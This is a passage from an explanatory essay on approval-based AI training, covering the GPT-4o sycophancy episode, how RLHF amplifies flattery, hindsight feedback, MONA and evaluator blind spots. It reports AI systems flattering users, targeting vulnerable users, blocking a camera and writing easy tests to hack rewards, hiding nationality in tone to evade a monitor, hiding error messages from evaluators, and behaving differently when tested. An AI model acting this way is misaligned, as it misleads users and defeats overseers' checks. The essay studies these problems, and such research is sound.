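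Han and colleagues limited the problem by keeping the weight on hearts low. They also suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply scores high on helpfulness. Adding the two scores lets a reply make up for being less helpful by attracting more hearts. Under the stricter rule, a goodbye would get credit for predicted hearts only when saying goodbye was useful.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

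OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that their relative weights shape the result. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory of users and to its training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

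A reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can teach a chatbot to flatter, even if the ratings are useful and nothing is wrong with the other rewards. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.5 points higher than a flattering one on the main reward and 1 point lower on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has 10% of the total weight, the honest answer leads by 0.35 points. If it has 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. The flattering answer leads whenever the thumbs reward has more than a third of the weight.

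OpenAI's automated tests before the release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it.

The user trial was a weak check on this fault. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well in a trial that counts them. The expert testers were judging by a different standard, so their unease deserved more weight even though it was vague. OpenAI later called its decision "the wrong call".

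Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would have isolated that reward's effect.

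Developers can also choose to make chatbots flatter users. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said sycophantic behaviour was trained in after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the usual objective, the reward minus a KL penalty. If the training algorithm solved this problem perfectly, the result would be

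$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

β is again the strength of the penalty on drift (Shapira and colleagues use β for its inverse). Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it the other 80%, and the reward model gives agreement 0.2 points more than correction. By the Bradley-Terry rule, that gap means labellers prefer the agreeing answer only 55% of the time. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 20:80 to about 148:80, so the model now agrees 65% of the time.

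| Cost of drift (β) | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

The labellers' bias is the same in every row. Lowering β to get more of what people like also produces more of what they approve of by mistake.

The starting model also matters. If it agreed with the false belief only 0.1% of the time, the same training at β = 0.1 would raise this to 0.7%. The bias adds few errors when the model already gives the correct answer almost every time, whatever the user believes.

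Real answers of each type vary in reward, so Shapira and colleagues state the condition for amplification as a comparison of averages over the starting model's answers:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\right]$$

Weak optimisation favours the type of answer with the higher average reward, but strong optimisation can favour a type because a few of its answers score very highly. Suppose every correction earns 0, while 95% of agreeing answers earn −0.2 and the other 5% earn +1. Agreement has the lower average reward, and at β = 1 its share of answers falls from 20% to 19%. Under stronger optimisation, at β = 0.1, its share rises to more than 99%, because training multiplies the probability of the rare high scorers by about 22,000 before rescaling. In this special case of overoptimisation, a developer who checks only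 average rewards could conclude that the reward model favours the truth and still end up with a sycophantic chatbot.

Picking the highest-scoring of several answers works similarly. If 20% of a chatbot's answers agreed with the user, and those answers always scored higher than corrections, picking the top answer out of four would raise the rate of agreement to 59%, the chance that at least one of the four agrees.

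Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor answers that endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or a challenge to the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

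The reward models therefore favoured correction on most questions, so optimisation should make a chatbot more truthful on those questions. The researchers confirmed both effects by having a program pick the highest-scoring of several answers. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. An overall average could hide this split, since a model can become more truthful overall while getting worse on a third of the questions.

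### Why people reward agreement

A reward model learns how much to favour agreement from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the average gap in reward equals the average log-odds with which people choose agreement in such pairs. A majority for agreement is therefore not enough to create a bias towards it, because a few outstanding corrections can offset many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose labellers compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to nine of these 55% of the time, but choose the tenth, an excellent correction, over it 95% of the time. The log-odds of choosing agreement are about +0.2 in each of the nine pairs and −2.9 in the tenth, so the average is −0.11 and corrections receive the higher average reward.

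Labellers may favour answers that agree with the user, whether the user is on the left or the right. The reward model can then learn to give higher scores to answers that agree with whoever is asking. Balancing the data by topic does not remove this bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the preference for agreeing answers. An agreeing answer may feel kinder, even to a labeller who does not share the user's belief. Or the labeller may share the user's mistake and think the agreeing answer is correct. They conjecture that, if the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

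Users who give a thumbs-up are rating answers to their own prompts, so they have a stake in being told they are right. OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers had no such stake because they rated answers to other people's prompts. Users know what they wanted, but they are poorly placed to notice their own misconceptions. The conjecture is plausible, but Shapira and colleagues did not test it.

### Subtracting the bias

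Since the gap in reward drives the increase, Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract it. When a user holds a false belief, an answer that endorses the belief loses

$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\right]}$$

provided this is positive, and nothing otherwise. In the example with a gap of 0.2, the penalty is 0.1 × log(e²) = 0.2, which exactly cancels the gap and returns agreement to 20%. They prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. All agreeing answers lose the same amount, so the reward model's other preferences, such as for clarity, still apply among them.

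The penalty removes only the sycophancy that training would have added, so in this example the chatbot still endorses the mistake one time in five. The developer also has to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. People often reveal a belief only by how they frame a question, and a neutral reply can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. If the software that detects agreement makes systematic errors, training may favor sycophantic answers that the software misses, just as it favors answers that a reward model scores too highly.

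A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so a developer would use one value for all of them. Shapira and colleagues did not test their own version, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. It is still unclear how much of the benefit of ordinary training such a penalty preserves.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

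Factual questions have answers that a researcher can look up. Someone who asks whether they were wrong to skip a sister's wedding may also get flattery, but it is harder to measure. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in *Science*, measured how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three collections of text:

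- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a response from a Reddit user or a professional columnist;
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which the community had judged to be in the wrong;
- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On the advice questions, people affirmed the asker 39% of the time. The paper reports that models were 48% higher and labels each model's bar with its difference from 39%, so the average model affirmed the asker about 87% of the time. A relative increase of 48% would have put it at about 58%. The Decoder also gives the differences in percentage points, from 38 for the lowest model to 55 for the highest. In relative terms,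 the models affirmed people more than twice as often as other people did.

The models affirmed 51% of the Reddit posters and 47% of the harmful acts. The overall figure of 49 matches the simple average of 48, 51 and 47, but it is a rough summary because the three numbers don't measure the same thing. The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts that the community had condemned, though any individual reader would have sided with some of the posters. Cheng and colleagues report that the result also holds when they compare the models with judgments from online workers. The figure for harmful acts is just the models' own affirmation rate.

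According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the rates for the first and third collections count only answers that clearly affirmed or rejected the user's action. For the typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, or 29%. The 87% is therefore a share of these clear answers only. Counting the other answers in various ways changed the rates, but the models still endorsed users' actions much more often than people did.

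According to The Decoder, Google's Gemini sided with the poster on 18% of the Reddit posts and Alibaba's Qwen on 79%. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models that are now old. The version of GPT-4o they tested dates from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew, so the thumbs reward added in that update cannot have caused its sycophancy.

### What flattery does to people

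Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or condemned their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version, compared with the critical one, on seven-point scales.

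| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received flattery felt more justified and were less inclined to apologise or put things right. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. The flattering chatbot also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the difference.

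The usual warnings, a machine-like tone and a statement that an AI had written the reply, had no significant effect on participants' judgments of the dispute. Participants trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Those who saw the adviser as objective were more strongly affected.

Despite these effects, people rated the flattering responses as better and were more willing to return to the chatbot. A company that trained a chatbot on those ratings would be training it to flatter. People gave the ratings straight after the advice, before they could find out whether refusing to apologise had lost them a friend, so later ratings might differ.

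The size of these effects depends on the comparison, which was between flattering replies and replies that told people they were wrong. There was no neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, the critical version condemned people whatever they had done, though some were presumably in the right. People who dislike unfair condemnation do not necessarily prefer flattery to a balanced answer. The experiments with imagined disputes partly avoid this problem, because the Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and they also found a preference for the flattering reply.

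### Users who are easier to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which predates the GPT-4o episode, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users for approval. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

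Because reward depends on the conversation, a chatbot can learn to encourage a bad habit only in users who approve of it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users give a thumbs-up when the chatbot encourages the habit, and the other 980 a thumbs-down. Encouraging everyone would lose far more approval than it gained, but a chatbot that can recognise the 20 from what they write can gain their approval without losing any from the rest.

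Such behaviour is also hard to find. A random sample of 100 conversations, each with a different user, would include only two of the vulnerable users on average, and none about 13% of the time. A test that used only typical users would miss the problem however many conversations it included.

Williams and Carroll decided in advance which simulated users were vulnerable and how they would respond. Their experiment is good evidence that optimisation can find such people, but it doesn't estimate how many there are. The studies by Cheng and colleagues suggest that many people are susceptible to milder flattery, since its effects persisted after they accounted for age, personality and experience with AI.

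### What developers reported in 2026

Developers now report on sycophancy in some system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but added a qualification about "wet blanket" responses. Penalising agreement too heavily could easily produce a chatbot that discourages people with good ideas, so a sycophancy test needs cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong.

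Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, describes its results on usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity as broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. These categories are much wider than sycophancy, and saying that one model matches or improves on another does not show how often either flatters its users.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of the audit transcripts, an examination of the model's internal workings linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The figure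 covers the whole audit, so it does not show that the model hides sycophancy. But if a model flatters less when it detects a test, its score will understate how much it flatters users. Developers can check for this by comparing test results with a sample of ordinary conversations, if they measure something other than whether the users were pleased.

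## Should approval come at each step, at the end, or after the outcome is known?

The people who received flattering advice in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated it before they could find out what harm it might do them. A month later they would have known more, but so much else would have happened that it would be hard to tell which results came from the advice. Early approval is easier to attribute to a particular action than late approval, but it is less well informed because it relies on a prediction of the action's results.

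Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and the quality of each step varies independently by about the same amount. A rating of the finished task reflects all 20 steps, so learning about one of them requires averaging out the other 19. If a rating of that single step had a random error as large as the usual variation in one step, it would provide as much information about the step as roughly 19 ratings of the finished task. More data can solve this problem, but it can't correct a systematic error in the forecast, such as when confident advice always sounds as if it will work out.

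### Waiting for the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chatbot's helpfulness depends on what people do after the conversation and what happens to them as a result. *Immediate feedback* is approval at the end of the conversation, and *hindsight feedback* is approval after the consequences are known. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates the consequences and shows them to the evaluator before asking for approval.

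Let z be the person's state of mind after the conversation, s the true state of the world, and U(s, z) how well things turn out if the person acts on z in world s. In simplified form, the two values are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[U(s,z)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s,z)]$$

The foresight value averages over possible worlds using the person's beliefs after reading the chatbot's reply, b. The hindsight value instead uses probabilities from a separate model, P, which has no access to the reply. A reply can raise either value by leading the person to a better choice, but making the person more optimistic can by itself raise only the foresight value.

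Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely says that the cheapest one has it. If asked for a rating right away, the customer expects a bargain and gives a high one. With hindsight feedback, the customer buys the television because of the false claim, learns that it isn't 8K, and then gives a low rating.

Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to lie, because its errors about a television don't depend on what the chatbot said. But the chatbot could still learn to steer customers towards products that the simulation consistently overrates, just as a language model learns to give answers that a reward model overrates.

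The simulation also has to run for long enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulation stops after N steps, it can misjudge the difference between two courses of action by up to γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, this maximum error is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. Users soon find out whether a television meets a requirement, but evaluating career advice might require a simulation covering years.

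### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated shop. The chatbot helps a customer choose among three products and can see each one's price and eight features, some of which are listed as "not specified". The customer can't see the features and has one absolute requirement. The customer's *true utility* is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 gets 0.77.

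The training used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of people. It played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose the better conversation in each of 10,000 pairs. In a check on ten scenarios, its choices always matched those of a majority of 30 people. The chatbots were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

After reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, the smaller chatbot earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the smaller model simulated the outcomes itself, which supports the claim that a rough simulation is good enough.

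Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and assigned half to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained on hindsight feedback. Each person received a product requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

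| | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Hindsight feedback (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

One chatbot helped its customers, and the other left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. A company that collected only the first rating would have seen practically no difference between the two. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility.

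Outcomes in the shop were unusually easy to judge in hindsight because the customers had one requirement, a table recorded whether each product met it, and nobody spent their own money. The study is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide harm, but weaker evidence that simulation would help with something like marriage advice, where there is no table of right answers.

Hindsight also covers only the choice the person made. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that the only suitable machine cost $950, although a $770 machine had adjustable racks too. The dishwasher the customer bought met every requirement, so the customer had no reason to complain.

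### Approving each step in advance

Waiting is risky if the learner can tamper with the outcome that the evaluator will see. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore propose that approval should never depend on the actual outcome. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent picks each action for its immediate reward alone, but the reward includes an overseer's forecast:

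$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here r^I is the action's immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. TAMER divides the work in a similar way, but MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns undeserved reward through a plan whose steps would not succeed on their own.

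In one of the experiments, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should earn only one point. But if the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in both boxes. If this takes ten extra steps, the agent loses 0.10 but gains 1 from the second box, so an agent that adds up future rewards learns the trick. A myopic agent loses 0.01 for the blocking move and gets no approval for it, because the overseer sees no use in the move, even if they don't recognise the trick.

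In the other two experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, did tasks in two steps. In one task it wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini wrote very easy tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. When trained with MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

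In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model avoided the penalty but still scored higher than should have been possible without knowing nationality. It had encoded nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

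Both methods received the same feedback at each step. They differed only in whether the reward for the final decision also trained the earlier step.

### What advance approval costs

An overseer cannot approve a brilliant move that looks like a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It baffled top players, who recognised its brilliance only after the game. A MONA agent would probably never have learned it. Such an agent can still outperform its teacher, though. If approval equals the value of following an expert's policy after the action, the agent provably does at least as well as the expert.

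MONA also does not address reward hacking in a single step. It cannot prevent sycophancy, for example, because a flattering reply earns its approval at once. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for future agents whose plans people may be unable to evaluate. They advise against using it on current systems and think developers should monitor those for reward hacking instead.

In practice, the hardest part may be building an overseer that forecasts well enough. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies this with a neural network on the camera task. In the data released by Farquhar and colleagues, the ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA agent never did, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes. These figures confirm the original report but are not an independent replication.

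Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with software that had learned to predict intended behaviour and hacking from examples. The best version never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The agent had barely learned the task and had little chance to learn to hack the reward, so it is still unclear whether a learned overseer would be safe.

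### Where the two proposals conflict

Liang and colleagues want evaluators to see outcomes, but Farquhar and colleagues don't want approval to depend on them. To test what happens when it does, Farquhar and colleagues changed the loan task. A frozen model finished the task using the agent's rewritten application, and the quality of its decision became the agent's approval for the rewriting. The agent was still myopic, but it again learned to convey nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a concrete example of how hindsight feedback can fail.

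They describe a range of possible approval signals, from the safest to the least safe.

| What approval depends on | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| How useful the action looks if the agent carries on | Misses good plans that the overseer does not understand |
| The forecast of a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a trick |
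| A simulation in which the overseer finishes the task | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| A simulation in which the agent finishes the task | Permits any trick that works in the simulation |
| The actual outcome | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the signal in the second row to be right in many cases. RLHS is closest to the fourth row, because a person acts on the chatbot's advice and a simulation shows the result. So the chatbot can gain by steering the person. This did little harm in the shop because the measure of success was accurate and the chatbot could not change that measure.

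When to ask for approval depends on whether the AI can alter the evidence used to judge it. Waiting for the outcome makes sense when a chatbot makes a recommendation and the customer can check the result, which the chatbot can't alter. Advance approval is safer for an agent that can change the tests, logs or sensors that measure its success.

The two methods could also work together, although neither paper tested this. Overseers could study how past projects turned out, then use what they learned to approve a new agent's steps before seeing the results. This would improve their forecasts, and the agent still couldn't earn reward by tampering with an outcome. This protection would weaken if the overseers kept learning from the same agent's results, because its successful tricks would gradually raise their forecasts. Developers could also collect hindsight ratings as a check, without training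 on them.

### Approving the reasoning or the final answer

A language model that writes out its reasoning can receive approval for each step (*process supervision*) or only for its final answer (*outcome supervision*). Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two in 2023 on difficult mathematics problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions. A reward model trained on these labels was then used to select the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The selected solution had the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers.

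Labels on each step show where a solution went wrong, which a wrong final answer alone does not. They can also catch faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. But Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

Scoring each step does not prevent reward hacking during training if the final reward still trains the earlier steps. In the MONA experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning led to reward hacking even though the agents received a score for every step. According to Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that adds up these scores learns a process that looks good and also earns a high reward at the end.

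Since 2025, outcome supervision has dominated where software can check the answer. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct, and it warned that using a learned model to judge steps invites reward hacking. Two months later, OpenAI researchers reported that penalising a model for expressing bad intentions in its reasoning could teach it to hide them and keep cheating. In November 2026, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, still described language-model agents as judged mainly on final outcomes, with no check on their reasoning or use of tools.

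This is largely because a program can check millions of final answers, while people have to read every step. The advantage of outcome supervision is much less clear for work that only people can judge, because a person who sees only the final result may not know how the agent achieved it.

### Facts that the evaluator never sees

Waiting for the outcome helps only if the evaluator learns the relevant facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what happened. In one example, an AI assistant has to install CUDA, a software package for graphics processors, and the evaluator reads a log of its work. The assistant can add a short command that hides error messages. If the log does not mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error.

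Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the evaluator thinks the two explanations for a silent log are equally likely. The values in this table are illustrative.

| What happens | True value | What the log shows | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | 6 | Success | 6 |
| Installation fails, error visible | −5 | Error | −5 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | −6 | Nothing | −3 |
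| Assistant skips the installation | 0 | Nothing | −3 |

Installing openly is worth 0.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. Installing with errors hidden is worth 0, but the evaluator values it at 1.5, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors. Installing openly would earn more approval only if the evaluator believed that more than five in six silent logs came from hidden failures.

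Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which an agent does worse work to avoid being underrated. For example, an assistant may fill the log with details the evaluator doesn't want, because the evaluator would take a short log to mean the assistant had done nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that any policy that looks best to such an evaluator but isn't must show at least one of these faults compared with the best policy. The proof assumes that each event always looks the same to the evaluator. The result holds even with unlimited feedback, so collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem.

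One remedy is to model what the evaluator believes. According to the follow-up paper *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), ordinary RLHF in effect assumes that those beliefs are correct. Lang and colleagues tested four cases with a simulated evaluator, whose exact beliefs they gave to the software. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four, while the version that modeled the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three, once by luck. Some uncertainty can't be removed, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. Feedback therefore can't show how the evaluator would value these two possibilities separately.

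Another remedy is to have the agent's full record reviewed. Li and colleagues train a second model to read it and report deception, while a third checks whether those reports are true. This reduced deception in their tests on small models. Hindsight can also help, because the user would discover the missing CUDA package as soon as they ran a program that needed it. But the dishwasher customer would not have learned about the cheaper machine from any later event.

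### Evaluators who approve of wrong answers

Evaluators can also have the facts they need but too little time to use them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage but had only three minutes to judge the answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The researchers used two reward models for the passage questions, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences.

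| | Passage, specific reward model | Passage, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Judgments that were wrong, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The answers were hardly more correct after training than before. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They also approved more wrong answers to passage questions with complete confidence. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own simple tests.

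Other researchers often cite this as evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and disagree. During training, the software cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passage. Because the model could not learn to answer correctly and the reward models could not check its answers, training could reward only persuasive arguments. In the programming task, the software also shortened about a third of the problems.

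Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for passage questions with the general reward model, this time supplying the full passage and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounted for most of the difference.

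Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check everything. This is true of many evaluators, but the paper did not mention that the reward models lacked the passage. Because they lacked it, the experiment looks like an extreme case of the problem that Lang and colleagues describe. It supports the claim that training on approval from a judge who can't see the facts can make a model more persuasive without making it more correct. It is much weaker evidence about RLHF in which both the model and the judge have the information they need.

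Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. They retrained only one of the three versions and did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so it is unknown how many wrong answers people would approve after the corrected training.

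## Does the learner come to want approval, or what was approved of?

Suppose approval training works. The judge knows the facts, the learner links each signal to the right action, and it reliably does what people approve of. It could still have learned any of several things, which would lead to different behaviour once conditions change.

Take a household robot whose owner presses a reward button whenever she sees it put rubbish in the bin. After a few weeks, it does so every time. It may have acquired:

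- a habit of carrying rubbish to the bin, with no view of the owner or the button;
- a wish for the rubbish to be gone;
- a wish for the owner to see it tidying;
- a wish for presses of the button.

"Wish" here means only that the robot would change its behaviour to get the thing if the usual method stopped working. While the owner is watching and the bin is in its usual place, all four robots put the rubbish in the bin and earn the same number of presses, so she can't tell from these sessions which robot she has. The kind of robot she ends up with depends on the learning algorithm, what the robot already knew, and any occasions in training when the four would have behaved differently.

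### Reward strengthens what came before it

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward need not become a learner's goal. His argument concerns *policy-gradient* methods, which include the usual algorithms for training chatbots. In their simplest form, they change the numbers θ that determine the policy like this:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

COACH's rule has the same form, with human feedback in place of the reward R. The reward sets the size and direction of the change to the policy π, but the policy takes only the situation s as input. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computation produced the action. If the robot was tracking rubbish when it earned a press, training strengthens that tracking. It strengthens a computation about the button only if that computation helped produce the action.

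Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. A clever robot that found the reward button would not necessarily become one. If it cares about removing rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, because pressing it removes no rubbish and would gradually train the robot to press the button instead of tidying.

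Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward as for reward itself, so selection for high reward doesn't imply that training will eventually produce agents that seek reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. Some algorithms have been proven to end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume that the learner tries everything. A person who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding it would have been.

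Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, disagreed. A system that understands the world well can choose actions by predicting which will earn reward, and he expects this policy to outscore one that simply tries to do the task. Turner's point about equal selection holds only if doing the task always earns the most reward. With human approval it often doesn't, because labellers overlook errors and users like flattery.

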